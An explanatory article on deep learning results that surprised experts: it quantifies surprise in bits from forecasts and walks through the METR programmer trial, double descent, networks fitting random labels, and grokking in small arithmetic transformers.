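# Deep Learning Results That Surprised Expert Expectations

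## What it means for a result to surprise experts

Deep learning means training large neural networks on data, and researchers have often failed to predict what their networks would learn. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI tried to teach a language model to add, but it only memorised the sums they showed it. MIT Technology Review reports that they accidentally left some training runs going for days instead of hours, and returned to find a model that could add pairs of numbers it had never seen.

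### How networks learn and how researchers test them

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. The input might be the pixels of a photograph or text encoded as numbers. The network multiplies, adds and transforms these values through many layers. The output might be a label for the photograph or a probability for each word that could come next. The numbers the network multiplies by are called its parameters, and the largest models of 2024 had up to a trillion of them.

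Training starts from random parameters. A program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. It then works out, for every parameter, which way a small change would lower the loss, and shifts all the parameters a little in that direction:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each parameter, and η for the step size. The program repeats this update thousands or millions of times. Engineers choose the data, the loss and the layout of the network, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. This is a large part of why its abilities are hard to predict.

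Training error is how often a network is wrong on the examples it trained on, and test error is how often it is wrong on new examples of the same kind. A network that labels all of its 50,000 training photographs correctly but gets 6 in every 100 new ones wrong has a training error of zero and a test error of 6%. Researchers care mostly about test error, because a flexible enough network can reach zero training error by memorising the examples. Performing well on data outside the training set is called generalisation. Fitting the training data closely but performing poorly on new data is called overfitting. For example, a wiggly line drawn through every dot on a chart fits those dots perfectly but misses the next one.

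Language models usually go through two main kinds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next piece of text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that no one demonstrated to the model.

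Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures performance on those tasks and is only indirect evidence about anything else. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that test tasks tend to be self-contained and that automatic scoring misses many abilities that real work needs. A model can therefore score much higher on a benchmark than people expected and still do office work much worse than they expected.

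### Surprise as a probability

A result is surprising when the relevant experts gave it, or would have given it, a low probability before anyone knew it. Surprisal expresses the size of the surprise in bits. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened,

surprisal = −log₂ p

An event's surprisal depends on the probability that a particular forecaster gave it. It is 0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for a probability of 50%, and one more bit for each further halving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in earlier tournaments) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the surprisal was about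 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts.

Knuteson (2007), in *A Quantitative Measure of Experimental Scientific Merit*, proposed measuring what an experiment taught by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the result beforehand. He chose a logarithm because the probabilities of independent results multiply, so their surprisals add, and a paper with two discoveries counts for as much as two papers with one each. In his example, the odds are 4:1 in favour of one outcome. The surprisal is 0.32 bits if that outcome occurs and 2.32 bits if the other does. Weighting each figure by its probability gives an expected surprisal of 0.72 bits, which is Knuteson's measure of the experiment's worth before anyone runs it. An experiment whose outcome everyone rightly foresees is worth close to nothing on this scale. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well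 AI systems choose experiments and predict their results, similarly starts from the observation that a researcher who can predict a result accurately need not use computing power to get it.

Pretraining loss applies the same formula, averaging the surprisal of each next piece of text under the probabilities the model assigned.

A result is surprising when its surprisal is far above the expected surprisal. Any exact sequence of twenty coin tosses has a surprisal of 20 bits, but it surprises nobody because every other sequence would have had the same surprisal. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' expected surprisal was about 0.16 bits, and the actual surprisal was 5.4 bits. If a forecaster gives an outcome a 0% chance and it happens, the surprisal is infinite, so *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022), a design for scoring scientists'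 predictions, caps how confident a forecast can be.

Experts can be surprised without having made a mistake. Outcomes they give a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and a forecaster who never saw such outcomes happen would be badly calibrated. Experts have misjudged a field only if outcomes they consider unlikely happen more often than they predicted.

### Direction, size, timing and cause

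Experts can be wrong about whether something works, how well, when, or why, and a result may surprise them in only one of these respects.

The trial by Becker and colleagues surprised experts because the effect went in the opposite direction from their predictions. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and for nearly all the tasks a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. Beforehand, 34 economists predicted on average that the tools would cut the time per task by 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The programmers expected 24%. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but even the low end is 40 percentage points away from what the machine-learning experts expected.

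That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026), the research group that ran the trial, repeated it with later tools, and its estimates showed a speedup instead of a slowdown. Returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both intervals include no effect. METR thinks these figures probably underestimate the speedup, because some programmers now refuse to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

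Surprises about the size of an effect are less dramatic and probably more common. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined 53,298 forecasts about 100 social-science projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect, but forecasters overestimated effects overall. Someone relying on such forecasts would often choose well between treatments but would tend to overspend when deciding whether a treatment was worth its cost.

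The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was surprising because it came so early. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Just before the announcement, the forecast date on the prediction site Metaculus was about 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Many experts did expect a result like this eventually. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts, and the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those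 seven problems.

When experts forecast the timing of a result, the number of bits of surprise depends on the deadline in the question. The olympiad result carried 5.4 bits with a 2025 deadline, and the same result would have carried fewer with a 2035 deadline.

Experts can be surprised by why a result occurs even when the result is familiar. Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told MIT Technology Review he is shocked that predicting the next word is enough for language models to learn language. He and his colleagues had a theory that seemed to explain the basics of why large networks generalise, but the success of these models persuaded him that their work had hardly begun. The cause of a result can also remain uncertain long after the result is established. Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible reasons for the slowdown in their trial and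 found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence on the other ten.

### Where past expectations survive

Calling a result surprising is a claim about what people believed beforehand, and the quality of the evidence for such claims varies widely.

The best evidence of surprise is a set of predictions collected for a particular experiment before its result was known. Forecasters in the programming trial read a detailed description of its design, estimated the same quantity the researchers later measured, and were paid more for greater accuracy. Such predictions can also show that a null result is surprising. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, observe that researchers usually compare a finding with the hypothesis of no effect. If they compared it with the average expert prediction, a null result could count as a surprise. The same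 applies to promising machine learning methods that turn out to have no effect. But such predictions are scarce, and in 2019 the three economists could find no systematic procedure for capturing scientists' views before a study. Many of the predictions that do exist are also single numbers. An average forecast of 38% doesn't show how much probability the experts put on a slowdown, so nobody can convert the programming trial's result into bits from that average alone.

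Numerical forecasts from tournaments, panels and forecasting sites come next. They are dated and anyone can score them, but they cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask. Some rest on few forecasters. A Metaculus (2024) question on when an AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem on its own had a median of December 2035 from just 17 people. Others are out of date. Mowshowitz warns that many of the Riemann forecasters had not updated their numbers, and he thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026.

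The wording of a question also affects a forecast, sometimes more than the forecaster's beliefs about AI do. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave only a 2% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. This was largely because the institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so a qualifying proof would have had to appear by the end of 2025. OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven problems, the Navier-Stokes problem on the motion of fluids, in September 2026, and the Riemann proof followed in November. Mayland's forecast will still very likely score well, but anyone who took it as an estimate of what AI could do by 2027 would have badly misread it.

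Papers, essays and survey answers given in general terms are weaker evidence of what experts expected. Authors choose when to write and seldom attach probabilities. A survey at least includes people who would not have written anything, and it is more reliable than an insider's impression of what colleagues think. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of conscious computer systems, experts in AI research and policy guessed on average that their own group's median answer to a question about timing would be 32%, but it was 50%.

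Accepted theory also implies expectations, and anyone can check it because it is published. For decades statisticians taught that a model's test error first falls and then rises as the model grows, but large networks have not behaved that way. Still, a theory may not show what experts expected of a particular network, because practitioners may never have trusted it in that case and theorists may disagree about what it implies. Alicia Curth, who studies statistics at the University of Cambridge, argued with her colleagues, for example, that the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity and that large models may fit classical statistics if complexity is measured better. A conflict with theory is therefore good evidence that an explanation was missing, but only moderate evidence that anyone expected a different result.

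Recollection afterwards is the weakest record because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that one would have predicted what one now knows. Explaining an outcome strengthens this bias. In the experiments in *Surprise* (2013), people asked to explain an event rated it as less surprising, and most of what scientists do with results is explain them. People can misjudge even their own recent experience. After the programming trial, the participants estimated that AI had reduced their working time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that at dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked whether an AI proof was still several years off, and he replied that one could no longer be sure. He wrote this down within a day, which helps, but he had already heard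 the news.

The story of Burda and Edwards is also a recollection, but it is more credible because it involves a plan. They had meant to run the experiments for hours, which they would not have planned if they had expected the model to start generalising after days of training.

### Whose expectation counts

Experts in a field rarely share a single expectation. On the Millennium Prize question for 2040, Murphy and colleagues found that a quarter of their experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. If AI's part in the proofs of 2026 satisfies the terms of the question, the event will carry less than 0.3 bits of surprise for everyone in the optimistic quarter and more than 1.7 bits for everyone in the sceptical quarter. The panel included highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The differences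 between these professions were small, so a different mix of them would not have removed the disagreement.

Distance from the work matters more. The timeline in Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz summarises, ends with the proof on 16 November, four days before the announcement. During those days the result was no surprise to Alpöge, while the public forecast still stood at about 2035. *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019) found a similar pattern in tens of millions of papers and patents: surprising successes came most often when people from one field published solutions for an audience in a distant one. Results may look surprising partly because news travels slowly between groups.

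Working closely on a subject doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about it, though. Many of the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, surprised the people who built it. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that expertise in a field did not make forecasts more accurate, and that more confident forecasters did worse. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), panels of five language-processing researchers voted on which of two research ideas had worked better and were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance.

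Which experts' expectations matter depends on how those expectations will be used. The wider field's expectations matter for predicting whether a company's announcement will catch governments unprepared. When deciding which experiments to skip because their results seem obvious, the relevant experts are the people who would otherwise run them. In the addition experiments, those people were Burda and Edwards, who would have stopped the runs within hours if they had followed their own expectations.

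## Double descent and what learning theory predicted for large networks

Large networks can memorise their training data completely and still do well on new data. Standard statistics textbooks considered this unlikely, and researchers who followed them would have kept their networks too small to discover it.

### Why statisticians expected a U-shaped curve

The textbook expectation comes from splitting a model's error into parts. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and fitting the same kind of model to each. Bias is the gap between the average of those fitted models and the truth. Variance is how much the fitted models differ from one another. For squared error,

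expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the randomness that no model could predict. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has high bias, because no straight line is right, but low variance, because swapping a few data points hardly moves it. A wiggly line through every point has low bias and high variance. As a model becomes more flexible, its bias falls and its variance rises, so test error should first fall and then rise, in the shape of a U. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a leading textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", and they describe this view as still widely accepted.

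The bias-variance decomposition is a mathematical identity, but it gives a U-shaped test error curve only if variance keeps rising fast enough to outweigh the fall in bias. Test error alone can't show whether this happens, so *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) recommends measuring bias and variance separately.

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when training performance carries over to new data, seemed to support the textbooks. Its best-known theorems have roughly this form, with high probability:

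test error ≤ training error + a term that grows with capacity and shrinks with the number of examples

Capacity is the range of labellings that a class of models can fit. One measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Another, Rademacher complexity, is how closely the class can match random labels on average. If a class can fit any labels, the capacity term in the theorem's bound on test error becomes so large that the bound is no longer useful.

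Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that learning theory's theorems guarantee success when a model class has low capacity but do not imply failure when its capacity is high. The guarantee covers the worst case over all possible kinds of data, so a very flexible class may lack it and still do well on the kinds that suit it. The prediction that memorising networks would fail came from statisticians' experience and intuition, not from a theorem.

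### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether ordinary image networks had low capacity in practice. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. One of their networks, a version of Google's Inception with 1.6 million parameters, labelled every training image correctly and got 85.75% of new images right. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again. It fitted every random label, even though the labels were unrelated to the images, and got 9.78% of the test images right, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.20% of roughly a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

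The team had expected random labels to stop training from converging, or to slow it substantially. Instead, training took only a little longer, and they didn't have to change any settings. They recorded their expectation only afterwards, in the paper reporting the result, but their reasoning was natural.

The experiment showed that several standard bounds were too loose to be useful here. A network that fits random labels perfectly has close to the maximum Rademacher complexity, so the corresponding bound allows any test error. Bounds based on VC dimension fail for a similar reason. Uniform stability measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one training example changes. It doesn't depend on the labels, so any guarantee based on it must also hold for the random labels, where training and test accuracy differ by 90 percentage points. A guarantee that allows such a large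 gap is far too weak to explain the good performance on real labels.

One remaining explanation was regularisation, which means techniques that discourage complicated solutions. With two of these switched on (random cropping of the images and a penalty on large parameters), Inception's test accuracy was 89.05%, compared with 85.75% with both off. Regularisation helped, but most of the performance didn't depend on it. The penalty also didn't stop Inception from memorising random labels, although it did stop AlexNet, an older network.

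In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose gradually with the share of random ones, so the networks were learning from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones. Fitting noisy labels perfectly creates a problem for any bound on the gap between training and test error. If unpredictable noise affects 20% of labels, even the best possible model will be wrong on 20% of new cases. A model with zero training error will therefore have a gap of at least 20 points, however much data it trains on.

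### The peak and the second fall

Belkin and colleagues proposed a single curve that covers both the textbook U and the success of large networks. They began with a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training is a linear regression on the features that layer produces. They trained versions of different sizes on 10,000 handwritten digits. Test error traced the usual U as the number of features rose towards 10,000. At 10,000 features the model could only just fit the training data exactly, a point they called the interpolation threshold, and it did no better than guessing on the test data. With still more features the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U, and they named the whole pattern double descent.

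Double descent also appeared in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in ordinary two-layer networks. For networks trained on 4,000 images of handwritten digits, test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, which is the number of examples multiplied by the network's ten outputs.

*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) suggests that the second fall in the ordinary networks may be an artefact of how they were initialised. Below the threshold, Belkin's team started each network from the trained parameters of a smaller one. Above it, they used random parameters, and the second fall begins exactly where the procedure changes. However, the team had also repeated the experiment with random starts throughout and could still see a double descent, although the results were noisier. The fixed-first-layer experiments didn't involve this change in procedure.

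Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues provided further evidence in *Deep Double Descent* (2019), using the same random starting procedure for networks of every size. They trained image networks and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, at many widths. In one experiment, they mislabeled 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained for 4,000 passes through the data. Test error peaked at the width where the networks could just fit the training set, then fell as they were made wider.

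The team then extended the idea beyond size. They defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error:

EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

"Deep Double Descent" (2019) defined a network's effective model complexity as the largest number of training examples that its training procedure can fit with an average error of at most ε. It hypothesized that when this number is close to the size of the training set, increasing it may either raise or lower test error. Longer training increases effective model complexity, so a large network should pass through this range during a single run. In many of the paper's experiments, test error did fall, rise and fall again as training went on. Adding data can also raise test error, because a network that easily fitted a small data set may only just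 fit a larger one. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. The hypothesis is still informal, since the researchers set ε to 0.1 by rule of thumb and could not say in advance how wide the range would be.

Wrong labels make double descent much stronger. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, one family of networks showed only a plateau near the threshold, which grew into a peak as the team added label errors. CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, produced a peak even with clean labels. Double descent over training time appeared only in runs with label errors. Nakkiran and colleagues think the errors stand in for anything that makes the data hard for the model to represent. They suspect that a network at the threshold has essentially one way to fit the data, so forcing it to fit even a few wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. A larger network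 has many ways to fit the data, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels with little effect on its other predictions.

### A case simple enough to calculate

Linear regression shows the same peak, and there it can be derived exactly. Suppose each of n training examples has p input numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with true weights b, plus noise of variance s². Least squares picks the weights that fit the examples best. When p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, so we choose the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same solution.

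The excess error is the average squared error on new data minus the unavoidable error s². For inputs of this kind, it equals the expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights.

For p below n − 1, the estimates are right on average, so there is no bias. Noise in the data throws them off by an amount that depends on how well the examples pin down every weight, and the average works out as

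excess error = s² p / (n − p − 1)

For p above n + 1, the n examples cover only n of the p possible directions, and the minimum-norm solution has no component in the others. The inputs favour no direction, so on average the examples capture a share n/p of |b|², the sum of the squared true weights. The rest is lost, and this loss is the bias. Adding the effect of noise gives

excess error = |b|² (1 − n/p) + s² n / (p − n − 1)

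For p from n − 1 to n + 1 the expected error is infinite. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove a more general version of these formulas, and credit the case of p up to n to work by Breiman and Freedman in 1983. With n = 100, s² = 1 and |b|² = 1, the formulas give:

| Inputs p | Bias part | Variance part | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
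| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 95 | 0 | 23.75 | 23.75 |
| 105 | 0.05 | 25.00 | 25.05 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

The peak in test error is almost entirely variance. When the number of inputs, p, is close to the number of examples, n, the examples barely vary in some directions, and matching the noise requires very large weights in those directions. With many more inputs than examples, the model can match the noise with many small weights instead. Variance therefore falls again, whereas the U-shaped curve assumes that it keeps rising as models grow.

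The table doesn't show that larger models are better, since the error at 1,000 inputs is nine times the error at 10. A model that always predicted zero would have an excess error of exactly 1, slightly better than the fit with 1,000 inputs. The table also has no first descent, because error rises from the start. Each row is a different problem, because the true function also has p weights. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that in this setting the lowest error always comes with fewer inputs than examples, and a well-chosen penalty on large weights always beats the minimum-norm solution.

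Other assumptions about the data make the largest model the best one. In an example from the paper by Belkin, Hsu and Xu, the outcome depends on 100 inputs, the model uses a random selection of them, and there are 40 examples with little noise. Their formula gives a total error of 0.67 with all 100 inputs and 1.04 with none, and every selection of 1 to 40 inputs does worse than using none. If the researcher instead adds the most important inputs first, the best model uses no more inputs than there are examples. Hastie and colleagues found that when a few hidden factors drive many inputs, error can fall steadily as the model grows past the threshold. Researchers in 2016 therefore couldn't have worked out from theory alone whether to build larger image networks, because the answer depended on facts about images that nobody knew how to put into the formulas.

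The same formulas show that adding data can increase error. With p fixed at 100, going from 50 examples to 95 raises the excess error from 1.52 to 23.80. Nakkiran's *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this effect.

### Who was surprised

Nobody seems to have collected forecasts before these experiments, so we cannot calculate in bits how surprising the results were. The evidence about what experts expected comes from earlier publications and common practice.

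Physicists had seen the peak decades before. Belkin's team had discussed why earlier researchers might have overlooked the pattern. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), a letter to the journal that had published the team's paper, cites a 1989 experiment by Vallet and colleagues that showed double descent in minimum-norm regression as the number of examples changed, and a theoretical result by Opper and colleagues a year later. In 2000 Robert Duin published curves from real data that look much like those of 2018. But Loog and colleagues agree that extending the pattern to neural networks and random forests went significantly further. Some methods in the older studies, such as support vector machines, showed no peak, so someone who knew all this work could reasonably have been unsure what a deep network would do.

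Practitioners already believed in large networks. A 2017 tutorial that Belkin's team cites recommended making a network large enough to reach zero training loss easily. So the second fall in test error mainly surprised people who trusted the U-shaped curve. Practitioners had more reason to be surprised by the peak, where a bigger network does worse. Nakkiran's team noted that both groups believed more data always helps. Its experiments contradicted this, but only near the threshold.

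The strongest case against calling any of this mysterious comes from Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argues that theory from before the deep learning era already covers large networks, provided one uses a bound that depends on which solution training finds instead of on everything the network could have fitted. For a model h with error between 0 and 1, such a bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

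test error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

P(h) is the weight the researcher assigned to h before seeing the data. If shorter descriptions get more weight, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the size of the compressed model in bits. If a network fits 50,000 training examples perfectly and compresses to 10,000 bits, its test error is at most about 26% with 95% confidence. Memorising 50,000 random labels in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which raises the bound above 100%. The bound therefore distinguishes a network trained on real labels from one trained on random labels, which VC dimension and Rademacher complexity could not do. Wilson reports that one team used this approach to prove that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

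He also reproduces the effects without neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows for higher powers, fits simple data sensibly and can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, can match corrupted CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still do reasonably well on new images.

This is a good argument that the results needed no new theory of learning, but a weaker one that experts should have predicted them. The bound can be computed only after a network has been trained, because it depends on the trained network's compressed size. A forecaster in 2016 would have needed to know why larger networks end up more compressible, which Wilson calls an open question. He also concedes that the older frameworks can't have been widely known, and that useful bounds of this kind for large, ordinarily trained networks became apparent only later.

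Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally to explanations based on the simplicity of the fitted model, because a model with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. Wilson's bound is a theorem that holds for any language chosen before seeing the data. But it gives a useful limit only if that language gives short descriptions to the networks that training produces, and the theorem doesn't explain why it would.

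Test error depends on the training procedure as well as the network's size. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) describes networks with 4,000 to 8,000 hidden units that reached zero training error but had very large test errors. Retraining with a different step size for 4,000 passes brought the test errors down. Wilson cites experiments in which even guessing parameters at random until the loss was low found solutions that generalised well. Those experiments suggest that good solutions are common in large networks, but the 2026 result shows that training can still end at a bad one.

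Researchers also dispute what the horizontal axis should measure. In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth and her colleagues replaced the parameter count with their preferred measure of complexity, and the curve became a U again. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this analysis left out deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) later applied a related measure to neural networks and found that the effective number of parameters they use on test data falls beyond the threshold. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* argues that the 2023 measure could never show a double descent because it defines complexity partly through test performance. Under the measure it proposes instead, the second descent remains for random forests. Even if the parameter count is the wrong axis, engineers choose the number of parameters, and the U-shaped curve misled anyone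 who used it to make that choice.

### Whether it matters in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent rarely appears in real applications. Engineers normally use regularisation and often stop training early, and both tend to remove the peak. Large studies of how language models and image transformers improve with size generally don't show it either. The two researchers make the same complaint about grokking, the delayed generalisation that Burda and Edwards saw. They still consider such puzzles useful for testing broader theories, and credit double descent with prompting researchers to rethink memorisation and the bias-variance trade-off.

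The evidence mostly supports the view that the peak in test error is avoidable. Nakkiran's team agrees that stopping training at the best moment usually removes it, although it survived in one set of image networks trained on clean CIFAR-100 labels. The peak is also easy to miss. In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026), ten hidden units or fewer were enough to fit every training set of handwritten digits, so the experiments showed only the final fall in test error.

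One possible reason language models show no peak is that many have too few parameters to memorise their enormous training sets, which puts them to the left of the threshold. Belkin's team estimated that even ImageNet might need about a billion parameters to fit exactly, more than many image networks of the time had. For models left of the threshold, the ordinary U-shaped curve may still be the better guide.

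The random-label result still matters, because networks that can memorise their data and still generalise are common in practice. The peak also matters to anyone deciding when to stop an experiment. A researcher who enlarged the fixed-first-layer model up to 10,000 features would have seen its accuracy fall to chance, with no sign in those results that a much larger version would beat every earlier one.

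## Grokking in small controlled experiments

In grokking, a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Burda and Edwards found the first sign of it when they left networks training on addition for too long, and they later studied it with three colleagues.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers of about 400,000 parameters, each on part of a table for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, and had them fill in the rest. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, so 90 + 10 = 3. The researchers encoded each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

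In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become near-perfect.

The team designed that run to show how late generalisation can begin. They gave it ten times the usual number of steps and switched off weight decay, a technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Weight decay more than halved the data the networks needed to generalise, compared with most of the other techniques the team tried. When networks trained on 25% to 30% of a table of ways to reorder five objects, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose together.

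Normal practice had hidden the effect, because engineers who stop training early usually do so once the loss on held-out data stops improving. In the division run, that loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling again, so the usual rule would have ended the run almost immediately. Hattie Zhou, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and Apple, asked in MIT Technology Review whether anyone can be confident that a model has stopped learning. Longer training does not always lead to generalisation. Networks trained on the operation x³ + xy² + y only memorised, even with 95% of the table and the full allowance of steps.

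### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one such network, a one-layer transformer, to add modulo 113 using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, then worked out its method from its parameters. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. Seven numbers divide the circle into steps of about 51.4°, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for the number 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for the number 4. Two school identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

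cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

These values belong to an angle of 102.9°, which is where 2 sits. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
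| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's score. The network used five circles, with the numbers wrapping around them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, and added up the scores. The right answer gets the top score on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores nearly as high on one usually scores much lower on another.

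Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

### Gradual change before the jump

Once the team knew the five frequencies, they went back through the training run and tracked them with two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its outputs, so it falls as the circular method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed from the outputs, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circular method instead of memorization.

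For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples without using the five frequencies. From then until pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which showed that the network was building the circular method even though the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. With that method already in place, the test loss dropped suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000 because weight decay removed the memorised solution.

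These measures would not have helped anyone decide whether to continue the run, because calculating them requires the frequencies of the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would happen.

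### Why the general solution comes late

One early explanation was that the parameters start out too large. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, measured their size by the norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. At large norms a network can fit its training data in many ways that generalise badly, and the good solutions cluster around some smaller norm, w_c. A network that starts at a large norm w₀ quickly memorises the data. If weight decay of strength γ is then the only thing still moving the parameters, it reaches w_c after a time

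t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay, and in a simple test network the delay was inversely proportional to weight decay. Liu and colleagues also used the theory to induce grokking deliberately. By enlarging the initial parameters and using little data, they produced it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, although it was usually less dramatic. Jeffares and van der Schaar, who doubt that grokking matters much in practice, point out that outside algorithmic tasks it has required this kind of artificial initialization.

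Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a competition between two mechanisms, or circuits, inside the network. One memorises and the other applies the general rule. Training with weight decay minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × norm²

where α is the strength of the weight decay. This favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that gives equally confident answers with a smaller norm. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network will memorise first and switch later.

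The memorising circuit should become less efficient as the training set grows, because it must store each new example. The general circuit already covers the new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions using networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, and networks that relied almost entirely on the general rule. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Networks should grok when the training set is well above this size, but not when it is well below.

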